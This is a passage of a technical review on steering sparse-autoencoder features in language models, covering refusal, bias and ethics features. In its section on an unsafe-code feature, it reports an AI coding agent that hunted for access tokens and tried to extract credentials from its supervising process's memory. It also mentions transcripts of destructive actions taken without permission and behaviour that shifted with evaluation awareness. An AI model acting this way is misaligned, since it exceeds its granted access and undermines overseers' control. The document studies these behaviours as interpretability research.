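In this formula, x is a prompt, G(x) is the text the model ordinarily writes after it, and G_I(x) is the text it writes with the intervention I. The description is z, and p(z | i) is the probability that a second model, the scorer, assigns to z given the text i. The scorer's input is the text followed by an unfinished statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and z is the candidate ending. Suppose the scorer assigns "apologies" a probability of 0.02 after steered text and 0.005 after ordinary text. The contribution to S is then log(0.02/0.005),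 or about 1.39. A description that fits both texts equally well scores zero, even if it is accurate.

The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every feature. A strong enough intervention makes any model repeat one word over and over, and a description of that word would get a high score. Paulo and colleagues therefore define strength as the average KL divergence between the steered and ordinary next-token probabilities, and adjust the intervention on each feature until its strength is within about 10% of a chosen value. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took this idea from them.

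Token change uses random passages as prompts, while Paulo and colleagues use passages in which the feature fires naturally. Their choice is probably better for an ethics feature, because it measures the effect on text where the feature would be active anyway. They take 40 such passages and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires. Ten passages go to the explainer, which is given the tokens whose probabilities rise most. The other 30 are used for scoring, where the model writes up to eight more tokens.

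Most of the reported results come from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Descriptions of real features scored higher than both descriptions of features from a randomly initialised SAE and shuffled descriptions of real features. This is decent evidence that the intervention score measures something real. Paulo and colleagues also found that it correlated negatively with fuzzing scores, so features with poor input-side labels tended to have effects that were easier to describe. They take these to be "output features", which are easier to describe by what they cause than by what activates them. The correlation is small, though, and fuzzing is an unreliable measure. In early layers, intervention scores were low for nearly all features.

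### What a feature reads and what it writes

The account by Liu and Deng applies projection to both halves of a feature. With e_i for the encoder direction and d_i for the decoder direction, as before, it uses two lists:

recognised tokens: W_E e_i

promoted tokens: W_U FinalNorm(d_i)

W_E is the embedding matrix. A token with a high score in the first list tends to activate the feature. The second list is vocabulary projection again, where FinalNorm is the final LayerNorm. Computing either list requires no corpus or explainer.

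Suppose the invented feature has the encoder direction (1, −0.5), and the model uses the same token vectors at its input and output. The first list is then 1.0 for "unethical", −0.3 for "sorry" and 0.05 for "table". The weights show both that the feature detects "unethical" and that it promotes "sorry".

This pattern should be rare in Gemma 2. The model uses the same matrix for input and output, and the encoder and decoder directions of its SAEs align closely, so the two lists mostly overlap. Neither list would show an apology that comes from the later layers. In Llama-3.1, which has separate matrices, the lists can differ greatly.

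Liu and Deng also measure how many features have a meaningful list. They count a feature as semantic if it passes three thresholds. Its top ten tokens must be spelled alike, those tokens must have similar vectors in the model, and the feature's effect must be concentrated on few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2 2B and 9B promote a coherent group of tokens. That share depends on the thresholds, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. The pattern across layers depends on them much less. In Gemma, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again near the end. In Llama, almost no early features promote a coherent group of tokens, but more than half do in the last layer. The share of Llama features that recognise a coherent group starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model.

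This may explain why vocabulary projection did badly on Llama's residual stream in the tests above, since those scores average over all layers and the projection reveals little in the early ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that projection predicts steered text worse in early layers. In Gemma's early layers, the lists look coherent but often just repeat the activating tokens. *From Input to Output* (2026), which builds on these methods, describes the same pattern. Depth also affects the output score that Arad and colleagues use to choose features for steering, because that score starts from a vocabulary projection.

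The spelling requirement suits a feature that promotes "perfect", "Perfect" and "perfection". A refusal feature that promotes "sorry", "unfortunately" and "cannot" would probably fail it, even though a person would see at once how the words are related. So an ethics feature that fails the requirement may still have a clear effect.

For the features that pass, there is good evidence that the projection predicts a real effect. Liu and Deng took 100 semantic features from each of several layers of Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B. They set each feature to zero on the text that activates it most and measured the change in the logit of its top promoted token. As a control, they removed a non-semantic feature of matched size active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features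 and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

These figures give the size of the change, but not its sign, for one token per feature. They come from removing a feature where it is strongly active. The later layers may respond differently when the feature is amplified in a conversation where it would normally be inactive.

### Effects that a word list misses

Both methods from Gur-Arieh and colleagues can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express. They give the example of a positional feature, which responds to a token's position in the text. Some effects of ethics features are hard to describe for the same reason. A list of promoted words can suggest a refusal, because refusals have typical wording, but there is no obvious token for a longer answer, a more cautious tone or a habit of asking for the user's reasons.

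The descriptions also don't distinguish promoting a concept from suppressing it. The explainer receives the top and bottom tokens and looks for a common theme. A feature that makes "sorry" less likely could therefore get the same description as one that makes it more likely, although the first might help to remove refusals and the second might cause them. The raw list does show whether a token came from the top or the bottom.

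A feature can even promote words with opposite meanings. Liu and Deng list a feature from layer 27 of Gemma-2 9B whose top ten promoted tokens include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". "Trust" is a fair description of the topic, but it doesn't establish that amplifying the feature would make the model more trusting.

The output test is also poor at detecting refusal, the behaviour that ethics features are most likely to cause. Its openings are the beginnings of ordinary statements, so they contain no request for the model to refuse, and most of the SAE features come from models without chat training. The fraud feature in Gemma could pass this test by producing texts full of scams, and its description would still omit the refusals that the feature causes in the chat version.

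## Amplifying a feature and reading the result

To find out whether a feature causes refusals in a chat model, a researcher has to amplify it in that model, on prompts the model might refuse, and read the replies. The code for this is short, but the replies depend on how the researcher changes the feature, how strongly, at which tokens and on which prompts.

### Three ways to change a feature

As before, x is the residual stream, a_i is the feature's natural activation and d_i is its decoder direction. The researcher can clamp the activation to a value c, add a multiple α of the decoder direction, or rescale the activation by a factor m:

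clamp: x′ = x + (c − a_i) d_i

add: x′ = x + α d_i

rescale: x′ = x + (m − 1) a_i d_i

Suppose an "unethical" feature has an activation of 14 on one prompt and 0 on another. The table shows what each intervention adds to the residual stream.

| Intervention | Activation of 14 | Activation of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | −4 d_i | +10 d_i |
| Add 10 | +10 d_i | +10 d_i |
| Rescale by 2 | +14 d_i | nothing |

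Clamping the feature to 10 weakens it on the prompt where it was already strong. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition to avoid this. Rescaling shows what the feature contributes to text that activates it naturally, and setting the multiplier m to 0 removes the feature. Rescaling does nothing where the feature is inactive, so it can't show what the feature would do in an innocent conversation.

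Clamping also raises the problem of reconstruction error. The obvious method is to run the SAE, change one activation and pass the new reconstruction x̂′ to the next layer, but the reconstruction was never exactly equal to x in the first place. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, add the error back:

x̂′ + (x − x̂) = x + (c − a_i) d_i

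Without this correction, the SAE's errors may cause some of the change in the text, so the fair comparison is with the model running on the unclamped reconstruction, not with the ordinary model.

### Strength, position, prompts and controls

A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the average length of the residual stream at the steered layer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* scales every decoder direction to length 1, then uses strengths of up to 1,000 on Qwen3-1.7B, 400 on Gemma-2-2B-it and 10 on Llama-3.1-8B. The average residual stream lengths are about 1,577, 772 and 35, so the maximum strengths are closer in relative terms, at 63%, 52% and 29% of those lengths. To compare several features, a researcher can match them by how much each one changes the model's next-token probabilities, as in the tests of output-side descriptions above. To understand a single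 feature, it is better to test many strengths, from zero until the text becomes incoherent.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) has a convenient notation for position, here with d_i as the direction:

x′_t = x_t + g_t α d_i

The gate g_t is 1 at the tokens the researcher steers and 0 at the others. Steering only the prompt changes how the model processes the request, as with the fraud feature in Gemma. Steering only the reply acts on the words as the model writes them. Researchers often steer both, but then they can't separate the two effects.

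*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) argues that many behaviours need steering only at the start of a reply. It leaves open whether the effect persists through the model's internal state or through the words already written. If briefly amplifying an ethics feature makes the model open with an apology, the rest of the refusal may follow from the apology alone. A researcher can check this by giving the unsteered model the same opening words and letting it continue.

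The prompts should include some with no moral content, some with a moral question or a harmful request, and some that sound harmful but aren't. XSTest, a prompt set that O'Brien and colleagues used, has good examples of the last kind, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Without harmless prompts, a feature that makes the model refuse only harmful requests looks the same as one that makes it refuse everything.

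The basic control is unsteered text from the same prompts. Negative steering is also useful, since a feature that promotes disclaimers when amplified should usually reduce them when suppressed. Steering with random features or directions at a matched strength shows how much of the effect any large push would produce. In *Steering grids*, random directions at the strength used for comparison reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so the useful comparison is between the kinds of change that the chosen feature and the random directions cause. When the researchers suppressed three features together, 7 of 72 replies contained meaningless placeholder codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 replies under random directions that distorted the residual stream about equally.

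### Why one high setting misleads

Amplifying a feature more strongly often increases its effect but makes the text worse. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports this pattern for seven kinds of question that steering was meant to produce. A researcher who tests only one high strength can easily record the effect and miss the drop in quality.

The effect can also reverse. The table shows two features of Qwen3-1.7B from *Steering grids*. The first row gives the share of replies containing a disclaimer, and the second gives the share containing a word from a list of philosophical nouns.

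| Feature label | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| humans creating art | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

The art feature behaves roughly as a simple account of steering predicts, but the disclaimer feature does not. Testing the disclaimer feature only at −1000 would suggest that it produces disclaimers, because suppressing it removes them, while testing it only at +1000 would suggest that it prevents them. At +500, the model replaces many of its disclaimers with talk of contemplation and introspection.

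Some of this reversal is just the text breaking down. The usual checks for very short replies and repeated words found no broken text at +500, but only 12 of 96 replies were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A third feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", also seems to reverse at +1000, but 88.9% of the replies at that strength are loops or word salad.

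Gemma-2-2B-it provides a cleaner example. Suppressing one of its disclaimer features at −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% of replies to 61.1% and increased the use of a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The vocabulary stayed almost as varied as in unsteered text. It is unclear how common such clean switches are. A screen of 50 Qwen features found no others, but it had little chance of finding any because the text had already degraded at the strengths that changed its style.

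An automatic scorer can show a reversal where there is none. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) use a scorer that counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". When they checked 160 replies against an independent judge, nearly all the replies the scorer counted as refusals were refusals, but it found only 57.5% of the actual refusals. At the highest strength it agreed with the judge only half the time, since broken text rarely contains a refusal phrase. The measured refusal rate can therefore fall at high strengths simply because the model has stopped producing coherent text. "As an AI" is also a common way to begin a disclaimer, so a similar scorer could mistake an ethics feature that adds caveats for one that causes refusals.

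### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In an early test from 2024, O'Brien and colleagues measured both the intended effect of amplifying a feature and its side effects. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, and an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

They did not choose the feature by its label. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. The researchers clamped candidates from this group to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe requests that includes many disguised as fiction or research. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect. The main results, with accuracy in the last three rows, were:

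| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

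Raising the amplification setting from 10 to 12 made the model refuse 5 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts, which looks like an improvement on its own, but it also made the model refuse 28 points more of the safe ones and halved its mathematics score.

The researchers found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so the model didn't lose these points by refusing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the steered model became much more likely to pick answer C. Amplifying a philosophy feature, which they found in the same way, could reduce accuracy even more, and it led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This makes it more likely that amplifying any feature strongly enough does this kind of damage, though the abstract suggests that refusal may be entangled with general ability.

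Clamping at low strengths reduced benchmark scores much less. The researchers clamped feature 22373 and a second refusal feature to 4 and tested the model against adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an algorithm optimises to prevent a refusal. The attacks' success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU fell by only three points and GSM8K rose slightly. In earlier trials on single features, the model's text mostly began to change only at strengths above 10. A strength that seems to have no effect on ordinary prompts may still affect the response when the model is close to refusing.

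A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. (The results for this model list 60.65% both as a refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts and as the GSM8K score, so one of these is probably a copying error.)

### The same feature in different contexts

An average over many prompts can hide effects that differ from one prompt to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. The researchers removed one active feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, in up to 64 contexts per feature, and recorded the change in every token's logit:

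Δ(c) = logits without the feature − logits with it, in context c

They then averaged the cosine similarity of these changes over all pairs of contexts. An average near 1 means that removing the feature pushes the logits in nearly the same direction across contexts. A low average has several possible causes, so further tests check whether the changes point in opposite directions along one line, fall into a few distinct directions, or stay within a small subspace.

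The analysis covered three SAEs of about 65,000 features each and two groups of features. Features in the first group were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or following a made-up rule. Only 3 of the 239 selected features had one consistent direction. Another 3 had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the categories. Features in the second group were involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction, although 19% showed some low-dimensional structure.

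The features in the first group still mattered to the model's performance. For one task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps copy whatever word the prompt supplies has to promote different words in different prompts, so a list of the tokens it promotes in one context would describe it poorly.

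These results come from removing features at one layer of a model without chat training, and neither group consisted of ethics features. A refusal feature could well be more consistent, because refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a test that uses only a few prompts, such as the fraud example, which used three.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric explanation for this variation. Because of superposition, the directions for different concepts overlap. On any prompt, a steering vector therefore has a part that moves the model toward the target concept and a sideways part that involves other concepts. The sideways part may help or hinder the steering, depending on the prompt. The theory implies that a researcher can estimate the size of this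 part in advance, but not which effect it will have. If that is right, better steering vectors won't make the outcome on each prompt fully predictable, and reports should show results by prompt as well as the average.

### Predicting the strength needed and the side effects

Features differ greatly in how hard a researcher has to push them. Khan and colleagues define the strength a feature needs as the smallest one that produces a fixed change in behaviour:

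α*(f) = min {α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ T}

B is the refusal rate on 100 prompts about safety-relevant subjects, and T is 10 percentage points. The researchers chose features that were more active on such prompts than on neutral text, and kept those that measurably changed the model's output. They tried eight amplification strengths between 0.25 and 20.

They then asked whether the SAE's weights alone could predict α*. Their main measure was crowding, defined as the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 nearest ones. Features in crowded regions tended to have a lower α*. In Gemma-2-2B-it, the rank correlation between crowding and α* was −0.29 at layer 20, −0.51 at layer 22 and close to zero at layer 24. It was −0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model and only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the relationship disappeared among the features that reached the threshold.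 Crowding can at best roughly rank features by α*, not predict its value.

This probably happens because steering one feature also pushes its neighbours. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one moves the residual stream 5 units along the other. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as well aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. This is suggestive, but they defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they selected, so a feature near the middle of that group would score well almost automatically.

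A more basic problem is that nearly every feature could pass the test. At layer 20, 88 of 100 features in the 2B model and 73 of 75 in the 9B model raised refusals by at least 10 points at some strength. In Llama, all 300 did. Probably not all of these are refusal features in any useful sense. Khan and colleagues shuffled their data as a statistical control, but this doesn't show how many random features would also have passed. They also left side effects for later work, and their prompts can't show whether the model would have refused harmless requests too.

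Duan studied side effects using 300 features in each of four models. Duan steered every feature by the same amount at the last token of the context, then measured whether the logits changed in a consistent direction across contexts and how many features at a later layer changed noticeably for each unit of change in the logits. Duan then used a simple statistical model to try to predict both measures from information available before steering, such as decoder crowding and the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits.

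The predictions were more useful for some models than for others. In GPT-2, features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects in new contexts than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54, where 1 means every effect lies along one line), and they disturbed fewer other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, but their effects were no more consistent. In Gemma-2-2B, the benefit was very small. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may fail on another.

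Consistency was only about 0.2 for every group in Gemma and Llama, which fits the finding that few features have one stable effect. In GPT-2, features in crowded regions disturbed more of the other features. If this also holds in larger models, the features that are easiest to steer may be the worst to test, because their neighbours could cause much of the effect. No study has tested this with refusals.

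### Replies that correct themselves

A model can also recover from steering partway through a reply. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered every token of the reply with an unrelated feature. They adjusted the strength for each feature until the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. A judge model looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt separately.

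In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was amplified. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved their answers this way in less than 1% of replies. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

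Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart, so the restarts are not good evidence that it detects the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue the off-topic openings of steered replies. It restarted more often (7% to 13.5%) than the steered model did in a matched comparison (2% to 3%), and its restarts nearly always succeeded.

The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of three kinds of continuation generated under steering. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 for the text that naturally followed a restart. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

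Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, and at high strengths the text degenerated before the model could recover. When the researchers applied the same strength to every feature, the restart rate peaked at only 2.7%, because that strength was too high for some features and too low for others.

These results may not carry over to ethics features. When features had labels, the researchers excluded the abstract ones, such as a feature whose label was about rejecting a user's request diplomatically. A model may be less likely to correct an unnecessary refusal than a sudden digression about body positions. If it does correct itself, a test that scores only the first sentence of each reply would miss the correction, and a single score for the whole reply would mix the steered part with the recovery.

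### What a report of the test must state

- The model, the layer, the SAE and the feature number, and whether the SAE was trained on the chat model or on the version before chat training.
- The formula for the intervention, including the length of the decoder direction and the treatment of reconstruction error.
- Every strength tried, together with the typical length of the residual stream or the resulting shift in next-token probabilities.
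- Which tokens the researcher steered, and when the steering stopped.
- The prompts, including harmless ones, with the number of replies and the results for each prompt.
- The same measurements for unsteered text, negative steering and random features of matched strength.
- How the researcher scored the replies, how often the scorer is wrong, and how much of the text was broken at each strength.
- Some complete replies from low, middle and high strengths.

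## Ethics features that bring refusals, caveats or unexpected effects when amplified

Amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview less likely to do something unsafe, because the model began to refuse. Anthropic describes this case in the model's April 2026 system card, and it is probably the clearest published example of an ethics feature that, when amplified, reduces the behaviour its label describes. In other models, amplifying an ethics feature has added caveats, shifted answers on another topic or produced the misconduct that the label suggests. Researchers picked most of these features by hand, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common each outcome is.

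### An unsafe-code feature that makes the model refuse

The test uses a transcript from Anthropic's use of the model as a coding agent. A user had asked for a bug fix and a signed commit (a code change with a cryptographic signature), but the model had no signing credentials. When the model reported this, the user objected that it had signed a commit before. The model then looked for credentials by inspecting the process that supervised it, searching the filesystem for access tokens, reading the code that handled credentials, and finally trying to extract them from the supervising process's live memory.

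The feature's label matches the text that activated it. The feature fired on and off throughout the transcript and peaked when the model proposed using two low-level tools to dump the supervisor's memory. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

Anthropic then added the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token, at a range of positive and negative strengths, and sampled new continuations. At each strength, it used a language model to judge how often the model kept searching for credentials, and also measured how often the model refused.

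Steering in either direction reduced credential hunting. With negative steering, the model didn't consider inspecting the supervising process and kept trying to fix the bug by ordinary means. With moderate positive steering, it stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to go on. This difference matters a lot to the user, but the rate of credential hunting alone doesn't show it.

These refusals appeared well before the text started to degrade, unlike many of the reversals that other researchers have found at high strengths. Anthropic also says the pattern recurs among features for overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions, but it doesn't report how many such features it tested or how many didn't show the pattern.

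In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic mentions this result in passing, without naming the features or giving plots or numbers. It is arguably the more worrying half of the finding, because slightly amplifying such a feature to make a model more careful could make it less careful.

### The dual-role explanation

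Anthropic believes that these features both represent the content of a forbidden action and carry a negative connotation. Amplifying a feature slightly makes the idea more salient, so the model is more likely to act on it. Amplifying it strongly brings in the negative connotation, which activates what Anthropic calls a guilt or refusal circuit that overrides the action.

Some invented numbers show how far this gets. Suppose the model acts only if it considers the action and then doesn't refuse:

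P(acts) = P(considers) × (1 − P(refuses, having considered))

In the table, steering affects refusal the same way whether the model is already pursuing the bad idea or would rarely come up with it without steering.

| Steering | Refuses, having considered | Considers (rare idea) | Acts (rare idea) | Considers (idea already present) | Acts (idea already present) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
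| None | 5% | 30% | 29% | 95% | 90% |
| Moderate | 20% | 70% | 56% | 98% | 78% |
| Strong | 90% | 95% | 10% | 99% | 10% |

When the idea is rare, amplification first doubles the rate of the action and then nearly eliminates it. When the idea is already present, amplification can't raise the rate further, so it only lowers it. This could be why the credential transcript shows no initial rise. By the time the user had objected, the model may already have been about as likely to start hunting as it could get.

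So two opposing effects can account for both of the patterns that Anthropic reports. The calculation requires only that the refusal rate rise later than the salience of the idea. But it works whatever causes the refusals, so it doesn't show whether the feature itself has a negative connotation.

For that part of the explanation, Anthropic compares the unsafe-code feature with emotion vectors, which are directions it extracted from the model's activity on stories in which a character feels a particular emotion. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all stand for negative, agitated emotions. The top three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of 0.13.

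A cosine similarity of 0.13 is small but probably not an accident, since two random directions in a residual stream with 10,000 entries typically have a similarity of around 0.01. The feature's direction and the "hateful" direction are still more than 82 degrees apart. Adding 100 units of the feature moves the residual stream by 13 units along "hateful", and less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies in that direction.

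The ten vectors also aren't separate pieces of evidence. Directions for hatred, disgust and rage presumably resemble one another, so a feature slightly similar to one will be slightly similar to the rest. It would help to know how similar the same vectors are to a feature for ordinary bugs or safe code. Writing about security holes is often alarmed or angry, and a feature could pick up some of that tone in training even if the tone has nothing to do with refusals.

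A different experiment in the same system card gives stronger, direct evidence that adding something negative can restrain the model. Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files, cut them off just before the destructive step, and sampled new continuations while steering the model. Vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed did the reverse. However, frustration and paranoia are not the emotions that most resemble the unsafe-code feature. The restraint also came with extra deliberation, whereas the credential experiment measured outright refusals.

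There is also a simpler explanation, in which the feature has no connotation. If Mythos Preview has a chain from particular dangers to refusal like the one Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, strongly amplifying "unsafe code" could make an ordinary bug fix look like a dangerous request, and the model would refuse it as it would any such request. The steering covered every token, so it could have changed how the model read the user's request as well as how it judged its own plan.

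One way to tell these explanations apart would be to split the feature's direction. If d is the feature's direction and u is the "hateful" vector, both scaled to length 1, then

d = 0.13u + r, where r has length √(1 − 0.13²) ≈ 0.99

Amplifying r alone would keep nearly all of the feature while removing its resemblance to "hateful". A thorough test would remove all ten emotion vectors. If the refusals continued at the same strength, the connotation along those directions could not be causing them. That outcome seems quite likely because the overlap is so small.

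The behavioural result also has three limits. The published plot covers only one transcript. Anthropic ran the analysis on early versions of the model and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during training, so the same feature may behave differently in the released version. It also reports no comparison with random directions for this transcript. Such a comparison can matter, as Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows. Steering against vectors for the model's awareness of being evaluated increased misaligned behaviour, and control vectors built from sentences about a train arriving or leaving had a smaller effect in the same direction. Steering in a random direction probably wouldn't produce a reply that calls the task unsafe, but it could account for some of the drop in credential hunting.

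The refusals themselves are therefore fairly solid evidence about that one transcript, while the negative connotation is still a guess.

### Later system cards and open models

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September don't repeat the amplification test. Both rely heavily on natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into short sentences. Those sentences can show that a model represents an action as forbidden, but they come from reading the activity, so they have the same limits as any other input-side evidence.

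The June card also reports that Anthropic tried and failed to use SAEs to measure grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model represents its work as something a grader will score. Anthropic suspects that either the SAEs had no suitable features or its method of interpreting features was inadequate.

Anthropic did steer against grader awareness in that card, using vectors made by contrasting two prompts. One prompt stated that the assistant was writing code, and the other added that it was in training and would be graded. Suppressing the difference made the model less likely, in its messages to users, to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, declare that it had followed instructions, or engage in "virtue signaling" about its conduct. The content of its solutions changed much less.

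A direction with no moral label controlled some of the model's moral-sounding language. So if amplifying an ethics feature adds remarks about integrity, the feature might be acting on the model's representation of what a grader wants to see. This evidence is indirect, because the directions studied here are not ethics features, or even SAE features.

Outsiders can't rerun any of these tests because Anthropic has not released its SAEs for Claude. A public equivalent would be a Neuronpedia feature with a label such as "illegal activities" whose top promoted token is "sorry" or "cannot". Such a feature would be worth amplifying as a test, but searching for those tokens would miss some features that cause refusals, such as the fraud feature in Gemma-2-2b-it, whose top promoted token is "scam".

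### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The first large set of measurements on ethics features came from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested 29 of the 34 million features in an SAE. Most of the 29 related to social bias or political views, and the researchers had chosen them all by the text that activates them. They varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and looked for effects on bias between −5 and 5, where general knowledge scores held up reasonably well for all 29 features.

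The results come from two kinds of multiple-choice test. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, measures how far a model's answers rely on stereotypes in nine categories. The other kind covers opinions on abortion and immigration. The table shows the main changes as the strength rose from −5 to 5. Anthropic gives them as percentages, but they seem to be percentage points, because it describes a fall from 25% to nearly zero as a 25% decrease.

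| Feature label | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | anti-abortion answers | +50 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | anti-abortion answers | −47 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Discrimination awareness | anti-immigration answers | −25 |
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias score | +10 |
| Gender bias awareness | age bias score | +13 |
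| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | anti-immigration answers | +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs | anti-immigration answers | +3.9 |

The first four results are the largest, and all four are predictable from the labels. So labels based on activating text were often a good guide to the effect, particularly when the label named a side in a political dispute, as "pro-life" does but "gender bias awareness" doesn't.

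Anthropic gives a similar explanation. It notes that its automated labels describe the topic of the text that activates a feature, but not necessarily whether the feature pushes for or against something. It also suggests that the steered model may overemphasise gender bias in its answers, which the benchmark then counts as bias.

*Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives sample replies to a prompt that asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model offered six completions, five with a female nurse and one with a male nurse. At strength 5, it offered one completion, with a female nurse, and added a caveat that nursing has historically been female-dominated but that many nurses are men. At strength 12, it ignored the nurse and talked about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

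Amplifying the feature at strength 5 produced both a stereotyped answer and a disclaimer about the stereotype. A multiple-choice test counts only the answer, which might explain how amplifying a feature for awareness of bias could raise a bias score. However, one reply at each strength is very thin evidence, and the female pronoun doesn't show an effect of steering, since five of the six unsteered completions also had one.

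The off-target effect on age is harder to explain, since the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age bias. Anthropic doesn't give a specific explanation. Perhaps the feature makes stereotypes in general more salient, in which case the word "gender" in its label would be misleading. It would be interesting to see whether the feature also raised scores for the categories Anthropic doesn't single out in the text.

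The figures of 10 and 13 compare strong suppression with strong amplification, and neither end is the ordinary model. The gender bias score rose by 10 points as the feature's strength went from −5 to 5. This doesn't show that amplifying the feature raised the score by 10 points, because the result would be the same if suppressing it lowered the score by 10 points and amplifying it did nothing.

In the political tests, the pro-life feature changed the answers on immigration more than five times as much as the feature for immigrants taking jobs. Anthropic calls this an off-target effect and suggests that the concepts may be correlated inside the model. A comparison with ordinary prompting supports that suggestion. Durmus reports that when a prompt told the model to be generally in favour of abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time. When the prompt told it to be generally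 against abortion, the figure was 51.45%. Nobody had touched a feature in either case. The model had evidently learned that these opinions tend to go together, as they do among voters, and a steered feature can make use of the same association. (The pattern isn't tidy. A prompt for strong support of abortion rights gave 40.85%, well above the figure for general support.)

An effect that is off-target relative to a feature's label isn't necessarily a defect of the SAE or of steering. It may match what the feature represents, which could be, for example, a conservative speaker.

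Amplifying some features reduced bias, as their labels suggest. Raising the strength of the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature from 0 to 5 cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. "Neutrality and impartiality" reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy. Both features' effects were properly measured against the unsteered model.

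The political neutrality feature is more ambiguous. Amplifying it raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic reads as neutrality on the issue, and raised anti-immigration answers by 24 points. But if each question has two options, a model that answers at random would also score near 50%, so that score doesn't show whether the model has a balanced view or no view.

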